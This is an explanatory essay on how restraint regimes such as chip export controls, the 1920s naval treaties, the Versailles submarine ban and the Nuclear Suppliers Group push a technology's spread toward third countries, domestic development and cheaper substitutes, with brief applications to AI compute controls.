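# How restraint on advanced technology shifts its spread to third countries and cheaper alternatives

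## What does it mean for restraint to shift where a technology spreads?

Governments have long tried to hold back technologies that could change the balance of power between states, including large warships, nuclear material, armed drones, fast computers, strong encryption and, more recently, the chips used to train artificial intelligence. They do this through restraint regimes, which are sets of rules that limit states' own building, use or sale of a technology, or deny it to others.

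Restraint on a technology rarely removes the demand for it. A country that cannot buy from one supplier may buy from another, build the technology at home or make do with something worse. Displacement is supply, development or use that moves to another place, supplier or product because of the restraint. The main difficulty is showing that the restraint caused the move. Technologies also spread because they get cheaper and more people learn how to make them, so a country that acquires a weapon after a treaty has not necessarily acquired it because of the treaty.

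The question now also applies to proposals to limit the most capable AI systems by agreement. No such agreement on AI development was known as of early December 2026, so anything older cases suggest about one is inferred from situations that are only partly similar.

### Mutual limits, supplier agreements and unilateral denial

A mutual limit is a restraint that rival powers accept on their own holdings or development. The naval treaties of the 1920s set such limits on warships. SALT I, which took effect in 1972, bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries agreed to freeze the development of ballistic missile launchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*

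In a supplier agreement, states that can make a technology adopt a common policy on what they will sell and to whom. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in force since 1996, 42 countries coordinate their export policies on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Such arrangements arose because US officials recognised after the Second World War that controls on goods for the Soviet bloc would fail if buyers could freely get the same goods elsewhere, according to International Business-Government Counsellors, a trade consultancy.

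Unilateral denial is one state's refusal to let others buy or use a technology it controls. In June 2007, for example, the United States began requiring a licence to export a list of dual-use products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The United States did not need other governments' agreement, and they did not have to adopt the same rule.

In the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the US Congress declared that multilateral export controls "are most effective" and that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". This policy statement doesn't prove the point by itself, but people who have run the system tend to agree with it. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, argued in testimony that unilateral controls eventually stop working, sooner for some technologies than others, and that the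 other producer nations need to join them.

Evidence about one kind of restraint does not automatically apply to another, because each leaves different people free to act. Unilateral denial leaves foreign competitors free to make the sale immediately. A supplier agreement removes the main competitors, so the buyer has to find a seller outside the group or build the technology itself. A mutual limit may not restrict sales at all, but it changes how far ahead the leading powers are, and therefore how hard it is for a third country (one that is neither a main party to the restraint nor, usually, its target) to catch up. This matters particularly for AI because an agreement between the United States and China would be a mutual limit, while much of the careful measurement of displacement comes from unilateral denial.

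### The routes

Restraint shifts a technology's spread most quickly when a government refuses an export licence and a foreign company with a similar product takes the order. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) looks for this effect in monthly trade figures from 2017 to 2024. It compares exports to China of products covered by US controls with exports of the same products to other destinations, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. US chip exports to China fell by 21%. Third countries' exports of chipmaking machines to China rose by 66.2% on average, or roughly $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. The EU's exports of these machines rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%.

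US exports of chip-making machines did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and Chinese purchases from all sources surged over the same period, nearly doubling in December 2023 from a year earlier. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 66.2% as American business that went to Europe and Japan. Rivals are also not always free to step in. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US can require licenses for goods made abroad with US technology, and Taiwan, whose chip industry has close ties to the American one, exported less to China after the controls.

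Switching suppliers also has drawbacks for the buyer. In *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth*, Yousif accepts that arms buyers can switch but finds that doing so hurts them financially, tactically and strategically. Baronchelli, who studied the small-arms trade from 1990 to 2017, estimates that embargoes reduced exports to the embargoed countries by 33% but did not stop them.

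A buyer refused a technology may instead develop its own. This takes longer, because the buyer first loses the product, then pays for research, and only later, if ever, has something that works. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the early stages of this process among Chinese firms that had been importing the products on the 2007 US list. Relative to similar firms, their imports of those products fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese companies that supplied them with the controlled products, patent applications in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled, but from such a low base that the increase was only about 0.07 applications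 per firm per year. A patent application also may not lead to a working product, and the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

Relocation differs in that the supplier itself moves. A company that cannot develop or sell a product under one government's rules transfers the work, along with staff and know-how, to a country without those rules. The best-studied parallel is in climate policy. Economists have long worried that steel or cement makers would leave countries that tax carbon, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) reviews research on this question. One of the reviews it cites concluded that large-scale relocation was unlikely because transport costs, local market conditions and incomplete information discourage companies from moving. It is much less clear that these frictions would hold back a software company, which has no heavy goods to transport.

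When a control sets a numerical threshold, makers can also respond by designing below it. If the control applies to any device that scores 100 or more on some measure of performance, a maker can legally sell one that scores 99 and put extra effort into whatever the measure leaves out. The buyer gets a product close to the forbidden one, and the regulator has to choose between moving the threshold and accepting the result. US controls on AI chips have used thresholds since August 2022, when the government restricted two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, and set performance limits to cover future chips of similar capability.

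Finally, the buyer may settle for a substitute, which is a different product rather than a copy of the withheld technology. It meets enough of the same need, often at a lower price and with lower performance. For a small state that wants to watch its border, a cheap aircraft that it can get may be good enough. Substitutes are easy to miss in trade statistics because they can fall under another product code or cost too little to register.

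### How much comes back

The displacement rate is the share of withheld supply that other suppliers replace because it was withheld. It closely resembles carbon leakage in climate economics, which the IPCC defines as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why the rate alone can mislead. A country withholds 100 units of some machine. Rival suppliers sell 60 more units than they would otherwise have sold, so the displacement rate is 60%. But each substitute does only half the work of the original:

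60 units × 0.5 = 30 units' worth of capability

Suppose restraint blocks 100 sales and rivals replace 60 of them with products half as capable. Buyers then get 30 units' worth of capability instead of 100, a 70% cut, even though rivals replaced 60% of the sales. A critic who counts sales and a defender who counts capability can therefore both be right about the same policy.

The example assumes the number that is hardest to find, the 60 units that rivals sold because of the restraint. If rivals' sales had risen by 90 units but 30 of those would have come anyway, the rate would still be 60%, while using the total increase would give 90%. The Chinese trade data do not yield a displacement rate because Bonnet and colleagues found no clear fall in US machine exports to use as the denominator, and the increase in the numerator includes a boom in Chinese demand. Dividing the two import figures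 from the 2007 rule, 89.5% and 55.4%, does not work either, because they start from different baselines.

Sanctions on Iran, which forced sellers to find new buyers, are a closer analogue. Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and Export Deflection*, found that after sanctions in 2008, two-thirds of Iran's non-oil exports went to countries that had not imposed them. The exporters had to cut their prices to sell there.

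Displacement can in principle exceed 100%. Most of the climate models that the IPCC surveyed put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at around 10%, but one study's estimates ranged from 25% to 130% depending on its assumptions. The high estimates assumed that larger producers have lower costs and that all producers' goods are interchangeable. Under those conditions, diverted orders lower a rival's costs, which helps it win customers the original supplier had not refused. Something similar could happen with a technology whose makers learn by producing it. Carbon is a simpler case in one respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whatever its source, while drones and chips differ from one maker to another.

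US export law uses a version of the double count. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an item controlled for national security counts as available abroad only if a country can get it from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality includes function, performance, maintainability and service life. The half-strength machine in the example would probably fail that test, though the buyer might still take it.

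Total capability also cannot always be calculated as 60 times one half, because for some purposes only the best single item matters. Two missiles with half the range, for example, cannot reach a distant target that one full-range missile could.

### More holders, or stronger ones

The number of countries or groups that hold a technology must therefore also be kept separate from the highest capability that anyone outside the restraint has reached. Arms-control specialists make a related distinction between "vertical" proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, and "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states.

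Restraint can increase the number of holders while leaving the most dangerous outsider weaker. For example, refusing to export an advanced system might leave 20 countries with a crude version when five would otherwise have had the advanced one. Which outcome is worse depends on the technology. With armed drones, a large number of modest systems may change many local wars, whereas with a pathogen or a powerful AI system, a single capable outsider could matter more than all the rest.

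Nuclear weapons show how the counts can diverge over time. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that China mostly stayed outside the US-Soviet limits for decades, but its forces were small enough not to encroach on the two powers' ceilings. Its current build-up will take many of its forces outside those limits within a few years. This will greatly increase the strength of the strongest outsider without changing the number of nuclear states. Whether the old limits contributed to the build-up is a separate question.

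### Telling displacement from ordinary spread

If a country was already pursuing a technology before the restraint, the restraint cannot be the whole cause of that pursuit. China, for example, was seeking to build its own chip-making machines before the United States began its modern series of chip controls in April 2018, starting with the telecommunications company ZTE. A 2006 Chinese plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a September 2015 roadmap set targets such as home-built machines for the most advanced chip-printing process before 2030. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024) reports that research spending at eight large Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls began.

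Dates alone can't settle whether restraint caused a shift, though, because people act on what they expect. In 2019, before any significant US control applied to it, the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time. CSIS attributes the campaign to fear of future controls. If that is right, restraint can cause displacement before it is formally imposed. Stockpiling in anticipation of restrictions also makes purchases surge in trade figures just before the restrictions take effect.

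A stronger check is whether refused buyers switched more than comparable buyers who were not refused. The 2007 US rule allows this comparison because officials first proposed to control 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after public comments and a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The two groups' research and patenting had followed similar paths before 2007, then diverged. But when the economists matched firms more closely, the rise in patenting remained statistically significant and the rise in research spending did not. Officials also did not pick the 18 categories at random. One of their criteria was whether China could get the item from other countries, which is closely related to the switching being studied.

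Few historical cases offer a comparison group that good. In some, though, the restraint was later lifted, so we can check whether the shift reversed. CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, says that US software makers were losing ground to foreign rivals while the US government restricted encryption exports, and won it back once the restrictions ended in 1999. Such a reversal would point to the restraint as a cause if nothing else important had changed in the same years, but a good deal else changed in software around 1999.

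A shift that persists after a restraint is lifted is weaker evidence about its cause than a shift that reverses. CEPA also describes how US limits on satellite parts led Europe to subsidise its own component makers. Such factories do not close just because the US lifts its limits. Displacement that began with the restraint can outlast it, so a lasting shift could be due to the restraint or to something else.

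### The same ideas applied to AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train one by running an enormous number of calculations over large amounts of data. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training at this scale needs many specialised chips, so a government can try to restrain AI by controlling those chips. It can also set a ceiling on training compute, but a developer can train a model just below it.

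Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that determine how the model responds. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can withdraw, as users found with the frontier models withheld in 2026. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. For a user who has lost access to a frontier model, an open-weight model may be the cheaper substitute. How good a substitute it is depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and another group of models reaching it.

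The displacement rate is harder to apply here than to machines or missiles. One download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, so there is no obvious unit to count, as there was for the 60 and the 100. Measures of use and performance have to replace sales figures, and the two kinds of measure seldom come from the same source.

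## What did the naval treaties of the 1920s do to warship building elsewhere?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed by the United States, Britain (for its whole empire), Japan, France and Italy, is the clearest case of a mutual limit among major powers. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, describe the race the signatories were trying to stop. The United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, Japan had just launched the world's largest battleship, and Britain had started work on four very large ships.

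The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, which were essentially battleships and battlecruisers (State Department, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1922).

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
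| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3 between the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Carriers could go up to 27,000 tons, with an allowance for two larger ones. The five governments also agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, apart from two for Britain and a few French and Italian replacements. They had to sink their surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets.

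### Building moved into smaller classes

The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have, as long as each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. A ship that exceeded either limit counted as a capital ship. The size limit hardly mattered for submarines, which were far smaller, but it gave navies that wanted the strongest ship they could build in unlimited numbers a reason to design cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Drone makers later designed below a threshold in much the same way.

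Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, argued during the Cold War that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Ernest May recounts the argument in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book. One way the treaty encouraged carriers was by letting each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The case is weaker for submarines, since every navy had already seen what they could do in the First World War.

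British orders shifted toward cheaper warships, but only slightly. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a history of Britain's private warship builders, counts only two capital ships laid down between the treaty and September 1931. Over roughly the same period, Britain built 19 cruisers, and private yards received orders for 19 destroyers and 15 submarines. Each cruiser cost about a fifth as much as HMS Hood, the navy's largest ship.

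Before the treaty, four private yards held contracts for battlecruisers of roughly Hood's size. Those yards and their competitors then received only nine cruiser orders between them, because the state-owned Royal Dockyards built the rest. Each cruiser cost a fifth as much as Hood, so the nine orders, spread over nine years, were worth less than half as much as the four lost battlecruiser contracts. The treaty caused only part of this shift to cruisers, because Britain would have ordered some of them anyway.

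The major navies still worried about each other's cruisers. At an unsuccessful conference in Geneva in 1927, the British wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns. Even with ships that small, they needed at least twice the total tonnage the Americans proposed, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site.

In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, divides cruisers by whether their guns exceed 6.1 inches. The ceilings for cruisers with guns above that size were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. Each country could have 52,700 tons of submarines, and a single submarine could not normally exceed 2,000 tons. Destroyers and cruisers with smaller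 guns had their own ceilings.

The London treaty also closed a loophole by dropping the minimum size for a carrier. The Washington treaty had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones counted towards no ceiling.

France and Italy did not accept the new totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The other three countries agreed that if building by a country outside the totals threatened the security of one of them, that government could notify the other two and exceed its own totals.

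### What the rules for non-parties covered

The negotiators of the 1922 Washington treaty worried from the start about countries outside it, and four of its articles deal with ships for those countries.

Article XV applied the limits on size and guns to any warship that a yard in one of the five countries built for a non-party. If Brazil had wanted a 40,000-ton battleship with 18-inch guns, no British, American, Japanese, French or Italian yard could have supplied it. Few yards elsewhere could build anything close to a modern battleship, so the rule probably put the largest ships out of reach for most countries.

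Article XVI of the Washington Naval Treaty required a government whose yards took a foreign warship order to promptly tell the other four signatories the contract date, the date building began, and the ship's displacement and main dimensions. This made it harder for a country to build up a friendly navy in secret, or to order a ship in another country's name and keep it, but it didn't block any sale.

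Article XVII of the Washington Naval Treaty barred a signatory at war from taking over warships that its yards were building for another country. Without that rule, a government could have let its yards fill up with "foreign" battleships and seized them when fighting started.

Article XVIII banned the parties from giving, selling or otherwise transferring any warship to a foreign navy. This may have been the most important of the four for third countries, because the treaty required several navies to get rid of old battleships at the same time. Buying one of these would otherwise have been the cheapest way for a smaller navy to get a battleship. South America was a plausible market. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart, 2019) recounts that Argentina, Brazil and Chile had been in a battleship race since 1907, when Brazil ordered two from British yards. We can't know how many old ships they would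 have bought.

The treaty still left much of the warship trade unrestricted. Article XV limited the size of each exported ship but not the number, and exports did not count against the building country's own ceiling. A British yard could in principle have built several 35,000-ton battleships for a country with no treaty obligations, apparently even during the ten-year pause. Signatories' yards could also sell cruisers within the size limit, destroyers and submarines to any buyer in any quantity. Yards in countries that had not signed, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, were free to build whatever they could.

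The four articles also cover only ships. An engineer could move abroad, and a company could sell drawings to a foreign yard, without breaking any of them. A limit on AI would have a similar gap if it covered trained models but not the people who know how to train them.

The London treaty of 1936, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, again covered ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party, so this rule lasted as long as the treaties did. The 1936 treaty also lowered the maximum gun on a capital ship to 14 inches, provided that the other Washington signatories accepted the same limit.

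### Did idle shipyards arm smaller navies?

The treaty sharply reduced naval orders at British yards. They had nearly £12 million of orders in hand before the negotiations, according to Miller, and £721,000 six months after the signing, a fall of 94%.

Some of that loss would have come without a treaty, because Britain was already cutting its naval budget. Spending fell from £156.5 million in 1919/20 to £80.8 million in 1921/22, the financial year in which the five powers signed, and then to £56.2 million in 1922/23. About three-quarters of the total drop therefore came before the treaty could have saved much money, and a large part of it was due to the end of the war. The government was also spending heavily on war debt, and since 1919 it had assumed in its planning that no major war would come within ten years. Most of the navy's big ships dated from 1915 to 1917, so they would probably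 not have needed replacing before the 1930s.

The battlecruiser cancellations, by contrast, can fairly be attributed mainly to the treaty, because the yards already had the contracts and the ships were too big for the new rules. However, the Treasury was looking for savings and might have cancelled some of them anyway.

Shipyards with empty slipways had good reason to seek orders abroad. Unlike a refused export licence, which leads the buyer to look for another seller, an agreement between rival governments to stop ordering warships leads sellers to look for other buyers, and they may cut their prices to attract them. Such an agreement could therefore make warships cheaper for third countries.

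The British Treasury hoped that foreign orders would make up part of the loss, which Miller judges naive or too optimistic. Foreign contracts came, but never steadily enough for a yard to rely on, and the industry still depended overwhelmingly on the British Admiralty. Most countries that wanted large fleets had their own yards, and buyers could also choose between experienced builders in Europe, America and the Far East.

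In December 1930, an MP asked why Britain had lost foreign warship orders over the previous year, and a minister replied that price was the main reason (Hansard, 1930). He did not name the winners. If they were French or Italian, the orders only moved from one treaty party to another. Foreign competition had also been growing since before the treaty. By 1923, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, France, Japan and the United States all had much larger shipbuilding industries than in 1913. The treaty was signed only in 1922, so it can hardly explain a decade of growth. *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding on the North-East Coast* (Paxton, 2017) dates the start of Britain's own decline to before the First World War.

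Smaller navies also had their own reasons to buy warships. South America's naval race was 15 years old when the treaty was signed, so Chile had reason to watch what Argentina bought with or without it. In Eastern Europe, new states appeared along the Baltic and elsewhere when the empires collapsed. Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*, a history of the interwar arms trade, quotes a forecast by Basil Zaharoff, an arms salesman for the British company Vickers. In October 1918, three years before the Washington conference, he predicted that these states would first arm "both for land and sea". He wanted Vickers to send representatives as soon as the states were free and to arrange their first public loans. A Vickers sale to one of them in the 1920s is therefore poor evidence that the treaty pushed the company's business abroad, since Vickers had planned to sell there when it still expected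 plenty of work at home.

Much of the idle capacity left the warship business. Beardmore, on the Clyde, made cars, motorcycles, locomotives and aircraft, but collapsed in 1930. Armstrong-Whitworth merged with Vickers on unequal terms. From 1926 the surviving firms ran a secret cartel that shared out the few Admiralty orders and fixed their prices.

Calculating a displacement rate for warships would require a count of export orders before and after 1922, by yard and ship type, and an estimate of what smaller navies would have bought anyway. The British record supports the rougher conclusion that exports replaced only a small part of the work that yards lost at home. It gives little reason to think that the treaty armed the smaller navies.

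### German submarine design moves to The Hague

The clearest case of warship design moving abroad in this period came from a different treaty, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which banned Germany from building or having submarines. In July 1922, German shipbuilders set up a design office in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, or IvS. Its engineers worked under Hans Techel, who had led submarine design at the German firm Krupp since 1907, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The German navy secretly supported the office, and the naval ministry put money into it in 1925, according to *The Inter-War Years*, a history on uboat.net.

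IvS sold submarine designs, and yards in other countries built small orders from them. AvtoTachki's *U-Booty Type IA*, a less scholarly source than the others, lists a 1926 contract for a Dutch yard to build two submarines for Turkey and a 1927 contract for three for Finland. Spain, Sweden and the Soviet Union also built submarines to IvS designs. According to Oryx (2023), Turkey ordered four more in 1936, two from German yards and two from a yard in Istanbul. The German navy seized one of the German-built submarines when it was finished in 1939. Article XVII of the Washington treaty forbade the five parties to take over warships built for other countries, but Germany had never signed it.

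The Versailles ban changed who designed the submarines and where, but these numbers do not show that it increased how many were built worldwide. Until 1930 no treaty limited how many submarines anyone could build or export, so Turkey and Finland could have gone to British, French or Italian yards instead.

It also left some of the buyers better able to build warships themselves. The Finnish boats came from the Crichton-Vulcan yard in Turku and were the first warships built in independent Finland, according to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Finland, which might have imported finished submarines, gained a yard with experience of building them.

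Germany gained the most. Its engineers stayed in practice at foreign customers' expense, and its navy could see how the designs performed at sea. According to Weapons and Warfare, IvS designs served as prototypes for three classes of German submarine, including the Type VII, Germany's main submarine in the Second World War. The ban kept submarines out of the German navy for years but did much less to limit German knowledge of how to build them.

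### Why an imposed ban works differently

Germany got nothing in return for giving up submarines, so its navy had a strong reason to evade the ban and paid others to help. Each party to the Washington treaty, by contrast, got a limit on its rivals. The British Admiralty disliked losing its lead, but it accepted parity with the United States because it expected the Americans to overtake it otherwise. Secretly moving battleship work abroad would have put that bargain at risk. Even so, all the parties broke the naval limits in many cases before the system collapsed in the late 1930s, according to RANE, a risk-analysis firm.

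The size of the cut also affects whether engineers go abroad. A total ban leaves them with no legal work in their field at home, so they must leave, change profession or break the law. The Washington treaty still let British designers work on cruisers, destroyers, submarines and two battleships. But skilled warship workers were already dispersing for lack of orders, as David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had warned in 1920, and the treaty made that worse. A treaty that banned nearly all warship building might have pushed more of them abroad.

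Finally, the two treaties differed in which customers they restricted. Versailles restricted only Germany, so any other government could hire German designers. The Washington treaty limited the ships its parties acquired as well as those built on their territory, so Britain could not get around it by ordering an oversized battleship from a Dutch yard. A British firm could have moved to the Netherlands to build one, but the navies most able to pay for it had all signed the treaty.

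## Did agreement among nuclear suppliers slow the spread or create new suppliers?

German submarine designers found work abroad in the 1920s because no other government had agreed to turn them away. From the mid-1970s, by contrast, the United States, the Soviet Union and most other countries that could export nuclear plants agreed on and followed common rules on what they would sell, although the two superpowers remained enemies in most other respects.

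The rules concentrate on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, because producing it is the hardest step in building a bomb (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). A country can either enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, or run a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Countries may also want enrichment or reprocessing plants for electricity programmes, so a seller can't tell from an order alone what the buyer intends.

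### How the treaty and the export rules fit together

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) also promised to move towards disarmament, as a forum of scholars run by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) notes. Diplomats from 187 countries met to review the treaty in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000).

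India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the treaty did not bind it. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, and it had separated that plutonium with the help of American technology. The NPT also still allowed its members to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The United States and the Soviet Union responded in 1975 by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France and West Germany resisted joining until Washington and Moscow pressed them. Under the group's January 1976 guidelines, members were to refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and any plant they did sell would come with IAEA inspections. They could still compete to sell reactors, because a reactor's spent fuel is of little use for weapons until someone reprocesses it. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed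 a secret Iraqi weapons programme, members agreed to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, and to control more dual-use goods.

The NPT restrains only the buyers that have joined it, but the NSG restrains sellers, so it can make nuclear technology harder to buy even for a country that has refused to sign the treaty. Having both superpowers in the NSG also mattered, because a buyer could otherwise turn from one bloc to the other. Romania had done this in the 1960s, when it turned to Western companies because the Soviet Union was slow to offer it power reactors.

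### When sellers compete

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) traces much of the early spread of nuclear weapons to competition between suppliers. A seller that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to a rival that doesn't. Buyers can therefore get better plants, lower prices and looser conditions by letting each seller know about the others.

India was good at playing nuclear suppliers against each other. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while American officials were arranging a research reactor near Bombay. India then kept the Americans unsure whether it had a Soviet deal. American companies later built India's first nuclear power stations, and the United States offered better financial terms than the Soviet Union would have. India also refused to put its imported facilities under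 international inspection and made separate arrangements with each supplier.

Gheorghe uses a simple formula to show how quickly a buyer's options grow. With ten possible suppliers, a buyer can pick four to bid against each other in 210 different ways:

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

If all ten suppliers agree not to sell enrichment plants, a buyer has no one to buy from. If one supplier refuses to join, the buyer can still get a plant, but that supplier can charge more because it has no competitors.

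In Gheorghe's account, only great powers can impose an agreement like this on the other sellers. This is easiest when one country dominates and hardest when several great powers compete intensely. The superpowers could not do it in the 1950s, when they were so suspicious of each other that both sold reactors to gain influence over buyers. By 1975 their relations had improved enough for them to work together.

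The model assumes that suppliers care most about market share, that governments control what their companies export and that countries want the bomb mainly for security. It covers only governments that have already decided to seek nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, so it does not explain why so many governments never made that decision.

Gheorghe identified the suppliers of the world's research reactors, power reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, about 1,700 facilities, and compared this trade with the number of states with nuclear weapons. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, seven had done so by 1974 and two more did between 1975 and 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea was the only addition, and South Africa gave up its weapons.

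Among the kind of countries that the export rules were meant to stop, the number of new nuclear states didn't fall until after the Cold War. India and Israel got the bomb before 1975, and Pakistan and South Africa got it between 1975 and 1990. The slowdown after the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began appears sharp, from seven new nuclear states to two, only when the earlier count includes the five powers that the NPT recognises, all of which had the bomb by 1964.

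The number of countries pursuing a nuclear weapons capability better supports Gheorghe's case. Between 1975 and 1980, twelve countries were seeking nuclear weapons, or had or wanted the ability to build them quickly. None of those that started trying in the later Cold War got the bomb, and by 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only aspirant left. Gheorghe thinks many of the twelve would probably have succeeded without the NSG, but the supply figures can't confirm that counterfactual.

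Members also did not always follow the spirit of the rules. In 1978, two years after the guidelines, a French company sold Romania "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. It offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists first extracted plutonium in 1985, but they could not get the foreign help they needed to build a full-sized plant.

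### Why two rivals enforced the same rule

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, focus more on pressure on the buyers. In their model, the NPT's benefits persuade most countries to comply, and the superpowers have to coerce the rest. Coercion takes so many resources that they can sustain it only if most countries comply voluntarily. Compliance depends partly on enforcement, because a government is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects someone to stop its neighbours from getting one.

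Each superpower also has to worry that the other will exploit its restraint. If Washington held back its allies while Moscow armed its own, the United States would have weaker allies and face stronger opponents. The two therefore collude, sharing the burden of enforcement and each accepting limits on its own allies.

Collusion between the superpowers to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only works if each thinks it is worse off when its own allies get the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union both learned this early, when the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. France acted more independently within NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. Their evidence of collusion comes from records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join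 or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), thinks they give too little weight to the wider Cold War. He points to Soviet fears about West Germany and to growing Soviet nuclear parity with the United States, which pushed both sides to stabilise their relationship. If he is right, the conditions that made cooperation possible may also have made some countries feel less need for a bomb, which would make it harder to say how much the cooperation itself achieved.

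Superpowers also relaxed enforcement against countries they needed. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under President Carter, recalled that Pakistan's nuclear programme had been the "big problem" in relations with the country, but that Washington would set it aside "for the time being". Pakistan, where the superpowers were least reliable as enforcers, later became the main illicit supplier.

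South Korea shows how hard it is to separate the effects of export rules from those of pressure on an ally. It began seeking the ability to build a bomb in 1969, after President Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence. It wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. According to Gheorghe, the United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors unless South Korea dropped the French plant, and the United States threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, the month the NSG adopted its guidelines.

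Gheorghe counts this as a success for the supplier agreement. Cooperation among sellers was essential, since the threats would have been much less effective if France had gone ahead. But South Korea also relied on American troops and finance, which gave Washington leverage that no export rule could provide. The United States had much less leverage over countries like Libya and North Korea.

### Can countries simply build their own?

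Export rules slow a country down only if it needs imports. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that one route to the bomb, enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, stopped requiring imports decades ago. A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier atoms drift outwards, so engineers can draw off gas with slightly more uranium-235. Because each machine makes such a small difference, the gas has to pass through many of them in turn.

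The United States had earlier enriched uranium by a different process, gaseous diffusion. Its diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Such a plant, he writes, would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He puts the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

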